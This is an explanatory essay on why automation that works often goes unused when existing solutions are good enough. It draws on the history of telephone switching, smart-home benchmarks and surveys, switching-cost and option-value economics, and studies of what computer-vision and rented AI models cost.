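# Why capable automation stalls when existing solutions are good enough

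## Capability, deployment and the solution already in place

Machines that can do a job often go unused for years, and one common reason is that people already have a way of doing it that works well. The American telephone exchange is among the longest recorded cases. At early telephone companies, switchboard operators connected each call by plugging a cord into the socket of the line the caller wanted. In March 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a switch that made the connection mechanically. AT&T, for a century the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in November 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, on 4 June 1978.

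In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, the economists Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) try to explain those 89 years. AT&T tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators did. A company history from 1937 described manual switching in that period as "fast, accurate, and dependable". The machines did not match operators on connection times and error rates until about 1917, and even then AT&T recommended them only for large cities. The arrival of automatic switching could be dated to 1889, 1917, 1919 or 1978, depending on what "arrival" means.

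### Five stages between a test and an economic effect

Most discussion of what AI can do is ambiguous in the same way. "The machine can do it" can mean five different things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

| Stage | What is true at that stage | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Test performance | A system does the task under test conditions, against a fixed standard | Benchmark scores |
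| Product reliability | A product on sale does the task nearly every time, in ordinary surroundings | Failure rates in homes and workplaces |
| Adoption | Somebody uses the product for the task, at least sometimes | Surveys of owners and users |
| Heavy use | People rely on the product for a large share of the occasions when the task comes up | Frequency and hours of use |
| Economic effect | Output or employment changes | National and industry statistics |

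Capability is what a system can do under test conditions, so it belongs to the top row. Deployment is the system's use in ordinary work or life, which begins with adoption. The capability-deployment gap is the difference between the tasks a system can do and the tasks people use it for.

Other writers divide the sequence differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the policy research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in common products and workflows, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use four stages in their 2025 newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*: models, products, learning by users, and changes in organisations and law. Neither list treats heavy use as a separate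 stage, which matters for a task as ordinary as switching on a lamp.

### Switching on a lamp

Smart-home tests describe a lamp to a language model in a few lines of text. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) gives a typical example, in which the master bedroom light is on, with a brightness of 65 out of 100 and three numbers for its colour. The model also receives a list of permitted commands and has to answer a request with the right one. The example comes from *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each. A model succeeded when it got every operation in an instruction right. The best of the 13 models tested, OpenAI's o3-mini with worked examples in its prompt, succeeded on 84% of valid instructions to a single device. GPT-4o succeeded on 47% without examples and 74% with them. Much stronger models have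 since replaced all 13, so these figures are out of date.

Someone who switches lamps six times a day with a system that works 84% of the time will see a failure almost every day. A 99% success rate is a good benchmark score, but it still means a failure about every seventeen days, while a wall switch may go years without one.

A product can also fail in ways that a simulation leaves out. In The Star's *The smart home never quite worked. Now it's getting an AI reboot* (2026), a New York Times columnist describes trying Alexa+, the AI assistant that Amazon released in early 2026. He first had to install a separate app from the bulb's maker and open an account. The assistant correctly set a porch light to go off at 10 p.m., but when he asked it to fade the bedroom light over an hour, it agreed and switched the light off at once. Amazon said it was fixing a bug in how the system dimmed bulbs.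 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, had a better experience. Its reviewer could ask for "the light over the sink" and get the right lamp, which the older Alexa could not manage. Two reviews are too few to estimate a failure rate. But the columnist's problems were with dimming software and account setup, and a test that ends when the model writes a correct command cannot detect either.

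The US Energy Information Administration surveyed 16,676 households in late 2024 and early 2025. According to its *Electronics in U.S. homes, by number of household persons, 2024* (2026), about 47 million of 132.5 million households had a smart speaker. About 13.7 million used one to control lighting, which is 29% of owners and 10% of all households. Half of the owners, 23.7 million, controlled no devices with it. The survey was done before Alexa+ came out, so the figures describe older, clumsier assistants.

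The survey does not measure how much each household uses voice control. Its 13.7 million include both households that ask for one lamp at Christmas and households that have given up wall switches. Amazon reports that Alexa+ has increased customers' use of smart home features, but the column gives no figure. Voice assistants must handle well below 10% of all lamp-switching in America, because few of those households can have put every lamp under voice control.

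Automating the lamp has almost no economic effect, because households do not pay anyone to turn on the lights and output statistics do not record a walk across the bedroom. Even in paid work, economic effects do not follow simply from deployment. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* compares American cities that mechanised their telephone exchanges at different times. Dial switching eliminated most operators' jobs in a city, but it did not lower overall employment among the young women who came of age afterwards, because clerical and service work grew. Ten years later, however, women who had already been working as operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work.

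### When the old way is good enough

The wall switch and the telephone operator are incumbent solutions, meaning tools, people or routines that already do the job when a new system arrives. An incumbent solution is good enough when the extra value of a better one does not justify the price of the new system and the trouble of changing over, such as retraining, rebuilding and the risk that the replacement fails.

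On this definition, whether an existing solution is "good enough" depends on how it compares with the alternative and on what it takes to move from one to the other. Examining only the wall switch or only the assistant can't establish this.

An existing solution can do worse on every test and still be good enough. Suppose a voice assistant never fails. It works from bed, in the dark and with full hands, dims the lamp to any level, and turns it off when the owner forgets. A wall switch does each of these things worse or not at all. But to use the assistant, the household has to replace bulbs that work, set up an account, connect the devices and explain to guests how to turn on the light, all to save a few steps a few times a day. For many households, walking to the switch is less trouble. The same assistant, performing no better, is worth having at once for someone who cannot easily reach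 the switch. The effort of switching over can also change, for instance if an electrician is already rewiring the room. AT&T's telephone operators stayed good enough in small towns long after they had stopped being good enough in big cities.

In 2015, 4% of American households lit their homes mostly with LEDs, and by 2024 the share was 63%, according to EIA's *More U.S. homes used LEDs over other bulb types for indoor lighting* (2026). Most households still controlled their lights from the wall. An LED fits the old socket and works from the old switch, and a household whose bulb has burned out must buy a new one anyway. Falling prices and federal efficiency standards also helped, so the comparison does not show how much the ease of replacement mattered.

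Saying that the existing solution was good enough is circular if slow adoption is the only evidence for it. It can explain slow adoption only where the new system worked and someone can estimate its extra value and the switching cost separately from the adoption record. The telephone case before 1917 does not meet the first condition, because AT&T's trials had not found a machine better than human operators.

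### What diffusion curves and exposure scores measure

Researchers usually picture adoption as a diffusion curve, which plots the share of potential users who have adopted a technology over time. The curve is typically a stretched S, with a slow start, a rapid middle and a plateau. Feigenbaum and Gross trace the study of obstacles to adoption back to Zvi Griliches's work on hybrid seed corn in 1957 and Everett Rogers's in 1962. The case Feigenbaum and Gross study roughly fits the S shape. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's system by 1930, 60% by 1940 and all of it by 1978. The LED figures look like the steep middle of such a curve.

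A diffusion curve depends on what its maker counts. In 2024, 36% of American households had smart speakers, but only 10% used them to control lights. The same choice lies behind a dispute about AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, write that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems weekly. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that such counts measure access and curiosity, and that what matters is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor sum this up as "deployment is not diffusion", using "deployment" in the narrow sense of releasing a product, not its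 use in ordinary work or life. Both sides can have their facts right, because one is measuring adoption and the other something closer to heavy use.

A plateau in adoption needs the same care. A good existing solution may only delay wider adoption, as with telephone operators, or it may keep adoption low permanently, as the wall switch perhaps will. The two cases look alike while adoption is still low.

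Exposure is the share of tasks or wages that a technology could technically affect, regardless of its cost or the quality of the existing method. By similar reasoning, nearly every electric lamp in the country is exposed to voice control. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues devised a common version of the measure that scores a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

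In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared these scores with its own usage records. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were exposed and Claude covered 33%. One task with the top score was authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies, but the company had not seen Claude do it. Anthropic suggests that legal constraints, software requirements, the need for human checking and the models' limits may hold such tasks back.

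The 61-point gap is only a rough measure of the difference between capability and deployment. True use is higher than 33%, because Anthropic's records leave out rival products and its method gives half weight to work in which Claude assists a person instead of doing the task alone. Capability is also higher than estimated, because Eloundou and colleagues were judging the language models of early 2023, and today's can do more. A good existing solution, a legal barrier or an unreliable product would each produce a gap, so the gap alone doesn't show the cause.

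### Two questions that can have different answers

Good existing solutions may delay the adoption of automation. Even if they do, that does not necessarily mean they mislead people who make capability-based forecasts, which infer dates or effects mainly from what AI systems can do and how fast that improves.

Whether good existing solutions mislead a forecaster depends on what is being predicted. A forecast of when a model will first pass a smart home benchmark can be exactly right even if people keep using wall switches for another thirty years. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who expects artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045, and note that both may be correct. A forecaster of economic effects may also have already allowed for the delay that good existing solutions cause, and so not be misled by it.

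Existing solutions might do little to stop people from trying a free chatbot but still keep them from relying on it for most of their work. Adoption would then look fast, but a forecaster who used capability and user numbers to predict employment would still be wrong.

Surveys of experts do not cleanly separate capability from deployment. Sarma and colleagues cite one in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They describe the later milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but they also list the 69-year gap among the effects of how a question is framed, so it is weak evidence of how long the respondents think deployment takes.

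The harder disagreement is over whether past delays predict future ones. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from factory electrification came two to four decades after its first adoption. They doubt that such lags must recur, since companies can distribute software almost instantly and a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the main obstacles are people's habits, organisations and law, which a better model does not remove. On their view, a breakthrough should not change estimates of how slowly the effects will come.

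## When a better machine is worth switching to

A business can partly calculate whether its existing solution is good enough by estimating how much work it has to do, what the old and new methods cost, and how much trouble the changeover will be. These estimates vary, so two businesses doing the same kind of work can correctly reach opposite answers.

### The switching rule

Suppose an owner has a machine that does a job, and a newer machine can do it at a lower running cost. Switching would save the owner the difference on every unit of work. If the newer machine also does the job better, the gain per unit includes the value of that improvement.

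On the other side are two one-off costs. One is the price of the new machine. The other is the switching cost, the trouble of changing over. To compare them with a yearly saving, the owner spreads them over the machine's life as a yearly charge that covers interest and wear. Switching pays when:

> yearly volume × (old running cost − new running cost + value of better quality) > yearly charge on the new machine + yearly charge on the switching cost

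This rule leaves out what the owner paid for the old machine. That money is spent whether the machine stays or goes, so it is not a reason for either choice. Economists call it a sunk cost.

Suppose an owner processes 10,000 units a year on an old machine that costs $10 a unit to run. A new machine would cost $7 a unit to run and $200,000 to buy, with a yearly capital charge of 20% of the price, or $40,000. Suppose also that the two machines do equally good work and the changeover is free. Switching would save $30,000 a year in running costs but add $40,000 in capital charges, so the owner keeps the old machine.

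A newcomer to the same business has no machine yet. An old-style machine would cost them $100,000, which means a yearly charge of $20,000.

| Choice | Running cost per year | Yearly charge on purchase | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps the old machine | $100,000 | none | $100,000 |
| Owner switches to the new machine | $70,000 | $40,000 | $110,000 |
| Newcomer buys the old type | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
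| Newcomer buys the new type | $70,000 | $40,000 | $110,000 |

A newcomer can be right to buy the new machine while a company that already owns the old one is right to keep it. The owner compares the cost of running the old machine with the cost of buying and running the new one, whereas the newcomer would have to buy either machine and so compares their full costs.

The owner gains from switching only if the new machine's running cost falls below $6 a unit. At $6, its total yearly cost is $60,000 plus $40,000, which is what the owner pays now. A new business breaks even at $8, so while the running cost is between $6 and $8, every new business buys the new machine and no existing business does.

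When a new machine is worth buying but not worth scrapping a working one for, adoption goes only as fast as old machines wear out or new businesses open. If the old machines last twenty years and their ages are evenly spread, about 5% need replacing each year, so the new machine takes two decades to take over even if every owner decides sensibly. LED bulbs benefited in this way because people who needed a bulb anyway could choose one as a first-time buyer would, without giving up a working bulb.

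Only the part of the price that the owner cannot get back is sunk. If the owner could sell the old machine for $50,000, keeping it would tie up that money, which at 20% costs $10,000 a year. Keeping it would then cost $110,000 a year, the same as switching. A $50,000 repair bill would have the same effect.

The other terms in the rule work the same way. If the new machine's output were worth $1 more per unit, the owner would break even at a running cost of $7 instead of $6. A one-off cost of $50,000 for retraining and lost production would add $10,000 a year and lower the break-even running cost from $6 to $5.

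Volume matters most when the new machine is expensive to buy and cheap to run. The $7 machine saves the owner $3 a unit, so switching pays only above 13,333 units a year, the volume needed to cover the $40,000 charge. That is the owner's adoption threshold, but the newcomer's is 6,667 units. In the nineteenth century, the mechanical reaper likewise paid only on farms above a minimum size.

The volume also has to last long enough to pay for the machine. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, describe Susan Helper's 1995 study of the adoption of computer-controlled machine tools by American car-parts suppliers. Among firms that stood to gain a lot in efficiency but had no stable customers, fewer than half bought the tools. A supplier that may lose its main contract next year cannot count on having enough volume.

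People do not always follow the rule. A manager may keep an old machine because the firm "hasn't had its money's worth" from it, which is the mistake of counting a sunk cost. If the new machine's running cost is $7, this manager and a careful one both keep the old machine, but for different reasons. If it is $5, the careful manager switches and the other may not. An observer therefore can't tell from slow adoption alone which kind of manager is common.

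### The value of waiting

Hall and Khan point out that the real choice is between adopting now and deferring the decision, whereas the rule so far assumes the buyer either switches or never does. The benefits of a new technology arrive year by year, but much of the cost falls at the start, and the buyer cannot recover it. Under uncertainty, keeping the decision open therefore has value, which economists call the option value of waiting, so a buyer should hold off until the benefits exceed the costs by a margin.

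The machine example shows how large the margin can be. Suppose the new machine now costs $5.50 a unit to run. Under the simple rule, the owner should switch, because the total cost falls from $100,000 to $95,000 a year. But suppose there is also an even chance that next year's model will cost the same to buy and only $4 a unit to run.

An owner who buys today will keep the $5.50 machine, because switching to the $4 model would save $15,000 a year but add another $40,000 charge. An owner who waits loses $5,000 in the first year, then has a 50% chance of being $15,000 a year better off. If the better model never appears, the owner can still buy the $5.50 machine. Waiting gains an average of $7,500 in each later year, so it is the better choice.

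If the owner considers four later years and ignores interest, the running cost at which they should buy at once falls from $6 to about $4.67. Waiting eventually stops being worthwhile, because as the machine on sale improves, each year of delay costs more and further improvements can save less.

Tewari, a venture investor, applies the same reasoning to companies adopting AI in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026). In the paper, a company can install a system now, run a small pilot, or wait a period and then decide. If it installs now, its system captures only part of the progress AI makes afterwards, because the company has built the software, data connections and controls around today's model.

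In the simplest case, the company learns nothing from installing a system that would help it later. Faster expected progress then makes waiting more attractive whenever the share of future improvement that a system installed today would capture is smaller than the chance that the company will want to adopt later. For example, if a company is 80% sure that it will want the system next year, and a system installed today would capture half of next year's improvement, good news about AI makes the company more inclined to wait. If the installed system would capture 90% of the improvement, the same news makes the company more inclined to install now.

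A pilot is better than waiting without one only when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. That could explain why a company would run many AI trials but commit to few, though Tewari has not tested this theoretical model against companies' records. The model also leaves out competition, and a company whose rival is already saving money may be unable to wait.

There is some evidence that real buyers behave this way. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that buyers' expectations about future improvements strongly influence whether they adopt what is on sale. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found support for this argument in firms' decisions. Hall and Khan also cite a 1998 thesis by Adela Luque, in which measures of uncertainty helped predict the adoption of robots and computer-aided design in American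 factories.

The evidence for AI is less direct. In *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied companies whose staff do work that generative AI could affect. After ChatGPT was released, these companies' share prices rose, but lenders also charged them more, by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. The researchers argue that ChatGPT gave companies an option to restructure their workforces. Shareholders would gain if a restructuring went well, and lenders would share the losses if it went badly. The results are consistent with this explanation, but they do not show that any company delayed buying AI because it expected something better.

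### A camera or a baker

Employers buy machines up front but pay for labour as they use it, so they have little sunk cost in workers beyond hiring and training. A new business and an old one therefore face nearly the same choice about whether to automate, and the main obstacle is the cost of the new system.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how large that obstacle is for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They went through the almost 20,000 tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and picked out by hand 420 that a vision system could do, such as checking that a tray holds the right items. Of these, 414 were in non-farm businesses. They excluded driving because it needs too much besides vision, and they excluded reading a gauge if a firm could more cheaply have the gauge report its value digitally.

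To find out how accurate a replacement would have to be, the researchers then used an online survey platform to ask people who knew each job how high someone's error rate could be before they were no longer considered qualified. An average of nine people answered for each task. For 33 tasks the researchers found nobody who knew the work, so they used the average of the other tasks, 92% accuracy.

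The required accuracy largely determines how much data a system needs. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues use, the number of training images rises so steeply that halving the error rate takes more than 300 times as much data. The total cost of a system is then:

> engineering to build it + data + first training + five years of maintenance, retraining and running costs

They discount later years at 5% a year and assume that computing gets 22% cheaper each year. For every task, engineering costs are $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. The cost of human labor is the workers' pay, including benefits, multiplied by the task's share of their duties.

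"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have gone off is about 6% of a baker's duties, so a camera that did all the checking would save 6% of the $240,000 in total wages, or $14,400 a year.

Svanberg and colleagues allow one hour of chip time, at about 40 cents, for every hour of human work, which they consider an upper limit. The baker costs about $24 an hour. But building the system costs $1,765,000, or about $388,000 a year over five years at 5%, and maintenance brings the total to about $631,000 a year. The bakery would pay that to save $14,400 a year, and the total doesn't include the cost of training images.

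The same $631,000 is easier to justify when it is spread over more bakers. Each baker's share of the checking is worth $2,880 a year, so the system breaks even at about 220 bakers. Svanberg and colleagues call this the minimum viable scale, the volume at which the AI system's average cost equals the cost of the human labour it would replace. This scale is the adoption threshold from the switching rule, with a worker in place of the old machine.

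They applied this test to every task and every size of firm and found that 23% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all pay in American non-farm businesses, so the part worth automating was about 0.4% of all pay. They also found that 36% of jobs included at least one task that computer vision could do, and 8% included one that an employer would gain by automating. Economists have since used the 23% figure in estimates of AI's effect on growth.

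The median employee works at a firm with 500 to 749 staff, where almost none of the vision tasks were worth automating. At a firm with 5,000 staff, under a tenth were. Even a firm as large as Walmart, with 1.6 million American employees, would leave about 15% of its vision work to people.

#### How far the 23% depends on the assumptions

The weakest input is the engineering cost, which comes from a single project that forecast demand from past data and did not involve vision. IBM supplied six engineers for six months at $40,000 a month each, or $1.44 million of the $1.765 million. Svanberg and colleagues apply the same figure to all 414 tasks, though a firm with its own engineers might pay far less.

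The share worth automating changed less than one might expect when Svanberg and colleagues varied their cost assumptions one at a time. It never rose above 33%, even with an 80% cut in engineering costs. If the system did work worth twice as much as the human's, the share was 30%.

They also tried a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a small team that costs $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year afterwards. That raised the share to 49%. The bakery would still need about 55 bakers for the system to be worth its cost.

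Vision work is scattered thinly across millions of firms. Cutting a system's price from $1 million to $100,000 makes it worthwhile for some medium-sized firms, and another tenfold cut, to $10,000, adds some smaller ones. Some tasks in small firms would not justify even a $1,000 system. If costs fell by 10% a year, less than half of the pay for work exposed to automation would be worth automating by 2042. If costs halved every year, half would be worth automating in 2026.

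The accuracy data are also limited. Some survey respondents may have had only a vague idea of acceptable error rates. About 40% of the tasks need more than 95% accuracy, which is above the accuracy range of the systems the researchers used to estimate costs.

Svanberg and colleagues tested whether their measures could predict unemployment risk across occupations between 2010 and 2020. The measures explained 10.9% of the variation, against 10.7% for the best earlier exposure measure. This is weak support, because the improvement is tiny and unemployment is only indirectly related to the decision to buy a vision system. A survey they cite measured adoption more directly and found that fewer than 6% of American firms used AI-related technology, but those firms employed 18% of workers. Scale is only one possible reason that larger firms adopted more, since they may also have better data and managers.

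### Automating part of a task

The bakery in this example must choose between a camera that does all the checking and no camera. Many businesses could instead use a cheaper, less accurate system and have a worker handle the difficult cases. A hospital might use software to sort scans into normal and abnormal and have radiologists read only the abnormal ones.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, models a firm that can choose any level of accuracy. The firm's total cost has three parts: wages for the part of the task that does not involve vision, wages for the visual work that the system leaves to people, and the cost of the system. Higher accuracy reduces the second part and increases the third.

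To estimate how much human work a given accuracy saves, Li and colleagues measure how much uncertainty the system removes. Suppose a biologist has to identify an animal as one of 500 equally likely species, and software narrows the list to ten. Uncertainty, measured as the natural logarithm of the number of possible species, falls from 6.2 to 2.3, or by about 63%. Assuming that working time is proportional to uncertainty, the software saves the biologist about 63% of the time.

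The assumption comes from psychology experiments in which people take longer to choose as the uncertainty of the choice grows. It may not hold for skilled work, where telling the last ten species apart could take nearly all the time. Li and colleagues cite a field experiment in which showing AI predictions to radiologists did not always make their diagnoses more accurate.

The cost estimates come from a new experiment in which Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size and difficulty, with 50 runs of each. For a simple yes-or-no question, a small system saved 80% of the labour. Using four times the data, five times the training and a model twenty times as large raised the saving to only 91%. With 500 categories, the same increase raised it from 35% to 75%. The last few points of accuracy are expensive, so a firm will often settle for less.

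The team also surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the jobs, about ten per task. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements each task involves and how much of it is visual, and five researchers checked the estimates.

Li and colleagues estimate that if each firm has to build its own system, the visual work worth automating accounts for 10.8% of the pay for all visual work. Partial automation makes up 8.4 points of that and full automation 2.4. The figure rises to 96.7% when all the firms in a narrowly defined industry share a system, and to 99.6% with one system for the whole economy. Even then, the automated work accounts for less than 4% of all American pay.

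These numbers partly conflict with one of the paper's main conclusions, that partial automation is often the long-run outcome and not a stage on the way to full automation. Most of the automation at firm level is partial, but in the economy-wide case 95.8 of the 99.6 points are full automation, because thousands of hospitals can share a cost that is too high for one. How long people keep part of the work therefore depends on how widely firms can share systems, which the model takes as given.

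### Why one study found 23% and the other 11%

Letting firms automate partially should not make fewer of them automate, yet the later figure is about half the earlier one. Most of the difference must come from how the two groups define and measure things.

| | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choice open to the firm | Automate the whole task or none of it | Automate none, part or all of the visual work |
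| Accuracy required | Worst error rate at which a worker is still considered qualified | Typical error rate of current workers |
| Pay that counts as exposed | All pay for vision tasks | Pay for the visual share of those tasks |
| Pay that counts as automated | All pay for a task, once a system is cheaper | Only the pay that the system saves |
| Share, one system per firm | 23% | 10.8%, of which 2.4 points are full automation |
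| Share, one system for the economy | 88% | 99.6% |

Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year on an inspection task that is half visual, and a cheap system could do 80% of the visual part. Li and colleagues would count $40,000 of a possible $50,000 as automated. Svanberg and colleagues would count none of the $100,000 if the system were not accurate enough to replace the inspector. If a fully accurate system were cheap enough, they would count the whole $100,000, including the non-visual half.

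Counting only the visual half also makes a system harder to justify, since the same engineering cost has to be recovered from a smaller saving. The accuracy standard has the same effect, because workers typically make fewer errors than the most an employer would tolerate. The most comparable figures are the two for full replacement, 23% and 2.4%, and the tenfold gap between them shows how much these estimates depend on definitions and inputs. In both studies, the share worth automating is small when each firm has to pay for its own system and large when firms can share one.

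### Renting a general model

Both estimates assume that each task needs a specially built system. Some of that development may no longer be necessary, because a business can now send a photograph or document to a general AI model over the internet and pay per use, without training anything.

Renting a model almost removes the purchase price from the switching rule. The maker bears the model's fixed cost and spreads it over all customers, and each customer pays a running cost that rises with use. The minimum viable scale then depends only on what it costs the customer to fit the model into the business. Renting also weakens the case for waiting, since the customer can often move to a better model when one comes out. In Tewari's terms, the system captures most of the later progress.

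Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would replace specialised ones entirely, partly because they expected fast-rising training costs to slow progress. That prediction has not held up well. Tewari, writing in September 2026, cites large gains on difficult benchmarks within a single year.

Their other reason was private data. One firm in their case studies made industrial parts and wanted a system to identify which part a customer needed from a photograph of the broken one. No AI company would have enough labelled pictures of that firm's parts to train on. A business can now give a general model its catalogue along with the photograph, which may make special training unnecessary. The firm would have to test whether that works for thousands of similar-looking parts.

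Language models can do some paid online tasks cheaply. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested them on the kind of tasks that researchers pay people to do in online experiments. The two most accurate models got 82.5% right at an average cost of less than 25 cents a task, and a cheaper one, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, got 78% right for 3 cents. Newer models have come out since and are probably more accurate.

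At 3 cents a check, the $14,400 the bakery spends on inspection each year would buy 480,000 camera checks, far more than five bakers could need. On price alone, the camera is now clearly the better choice.

Errors reduce the machine's cost advantage. At 78% accuracy, each correct answer still costs under 4 cents, but only if somebody can tell which answers are correct. If a baker earning $24 an hour takes thirty seconds to check each answer, that adds 20 cents per answer and cancels most of the saving.

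Failed attempts also cost money. *AutoDataBench* (2026) covers a harder job, in which AI agents write tasks for training other models. Including rejected work, each usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the model. One model cost 2.3 times as much as another with nearly the same score. When one agent got a longer time limit, it spent 3.4 times as much and produced about three times as many usable tasks, so the cost per usable task rose from $11.88 to $12.62. Buyers can rent this kind of work in small amounts, but it does not get much cheaper with volume.

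Businesses' use of Claude also suggests that the price of the model is no longer the main obstacle. Anthropic (2025) examined which tasks its business customers automate when they pay by the amount of text processed. Computer and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks but made up much more of the use, and more expensive tasks tended to be more common overall. Anthropic concludes that cost matters little to this pattern, and that businesses choose tasks that the model does well and that are worth more than the fee.

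That conclusion covers only firms that already rent the model. A firm that rejected a project because of its total cost would not appear in the records, and the fee doesn't include the cost of the customer's own engineers. Still, if the price of the model mattered much, one would expect businesses to favor cheap tasks.

Spending surveys support the same conclusion. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that more than half of their firms had already invested in AI, although many smaller firms were only beginning. The *AI Survey Appendix* reports figures from a survey of finance chiefs that Duke University runs with two Federal Reserve banks. The median firm, with 118 employees, expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. That is 2% of the cost of building one system in Svanberg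 and colleagues' main estimate, so the typical firm must be buying or renting AI that somebody else developed. The average was $8.3 million because a few very large firms spend far more.

However, small budgets are not evidence that the firms have automated whole tasks. The same executives estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025, and they expected a 3.0% gain in 2026.

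A firm that rents a model still has to pay to fit it to the business. *The last mile problem in AI*, published by Brookings and written by two of the researchers behind the 23% estimate, argues that this customisation is expensive even where ready-made models exist. The bare-bones case in the researchers' study is probably the closest to renting a model, since data and computing are free and the firm pays only a small team of engineers. In that case, just under half of the exposed pay was worth automating. The share should be much closer to the 88% for a shared system where an employee can connect a general model in an afternoon, but it could be below half where the model has to work with old software or where mistakes are dangerous.

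Those engineering costs may also fall, since AI systems now write software. But the bakery would still have to put a camera where the ingredients arrive, decide who is responsible when the system passes bad flour, and find a use for the time it frees. Checking takes 6% of a baker's day, about 29 minutes. Across five bakers that is less than a third of one job, so the bakery cannot employ one fewer baker. It saves $14,400 only if it can cut everyone's hours slightly or fill those minutes with work worth as much.

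## Smart homes: small gains over switches and thermostats

A machine that takes over a chore at home is worth buying only if it saves time, lowers energy bills or adds comfort, because a household has no wage bill to cut. For lighting and temperature control these gains are small, and the existing switch or thermostat is cheap and already installed.

### From X10 to connected bulbs

Households could automate their lamps long before they had the internet. In 1975 engineers at Pico Electronics, a small Scottish company, developed X10, which sent commands to lamps and appliances over a house's existing electrical wiring. An owner plugged a lamp into a small module, set the module's address with two dials, and then switched the lamp from a console in another room. Electrical noise from other appliances could block the signal, and the basic modules sent no reply, so the owner could not tell from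 the console that a lamp had missed its command. X10 became popular with hobbyists but was never widely used beyond them.

Home wifi and smartphones made connected devices much easier to sell. Nest released its thermostat in 2011 and Philips its Hue bulbs in 2012, and other companies soon began selling phone-operated locks, video doorbells and voice assistants.

The best recent American figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Pew asked only about thermostats, doorbells and vacuum cleaners with AI features, such as a thermostat that learns when a household wants heat. The only recent figures for bulbs and locks come from a survey by Reviews.org, a commercial product-review site, reported in PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (2026).

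| Device | Adults who have one with AI features (Pew Research Center) | Households with any smart version (Reviews.org, in PetaPixel) |
|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | 35% | no figure |
| Video doorbell | 18% | 39% |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 13% | no figure |
| Thermostat | 11% | 31% |
| Lighting | not asked | 24% |
| Door lock | not asked | 19% |

Some of the gap between the columns must come from the wording, since only one survey counts a doorbell with a plain camera. A company that reviews gadgets may also attract respondents who like them. Either way, most American homes still have ordinary lights, locks and thermostats. The same holds in the European Union, where Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) reports that 14% of people used a connected system to manage home energy in 2024, while 58% used a connected television.

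### What a smart bulb saves in a year

A wall switch costs a few dollars and usually comes with the house. It acts at once, it sits by the door where people need it, and a visitor can use it without instructions. Assuming a cautious lifespan of 30,000 operations, a switch used six times a day will last almost 14 years.

A smart bulb also depends on the switch it is meant to replace. It needs constant power to receive commands, so if a guest turns it off at the wall, it won't respond to a phone or timer. The owner can tape over the switch or replace it with a smart one that still works by hand, which requires rewiring and sometimes an electrician.

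EIA's 2024 survey gives no sign that other people in the house are the main obstacle. Among owners of smart speakers, 28% of those living alone used one to control lights, against 29% in larger households. The comparison is rough, since people who live alone may have fewer lamps worth controlling, which could hide a difference.

No one seems to have measured how much time smart lighting saves, so this estimate rests on assumptions that a reader can change. Suppose a household fits ten smart bulbs and switches lights 20 times a day. Sixteen of those times, somebody is walking past the switch anyway, and a spoken command or a phone is no quicker than using it. The other four times, somebody would have to get up from a bed or a sofa, which takes 15 seconds, while the command takes five. Under these assumptions, the household saves 40 seconds a day.

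| Item | Assumption | Minutes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trips avoided | 4 a day, saving 10 seconds each | +243 |
| Setting up | 2 hours, spread over five years | −24 |
| Missed commands | 1% of commands, costing 30 seconds each | −7 |
| Larger faults | 6 a year, costing 20 minutes each | −120 |
| Net saving | | +92 |

The household gains about an hour and a half a year, or 15 seconds a day, before counting the extra price of the bulbs. A larger fault is something like a new router that every bulb has to join, or an app that requires a new login. With twelve of these faults a year instead of six, the household would lose about half an hour a year overall.

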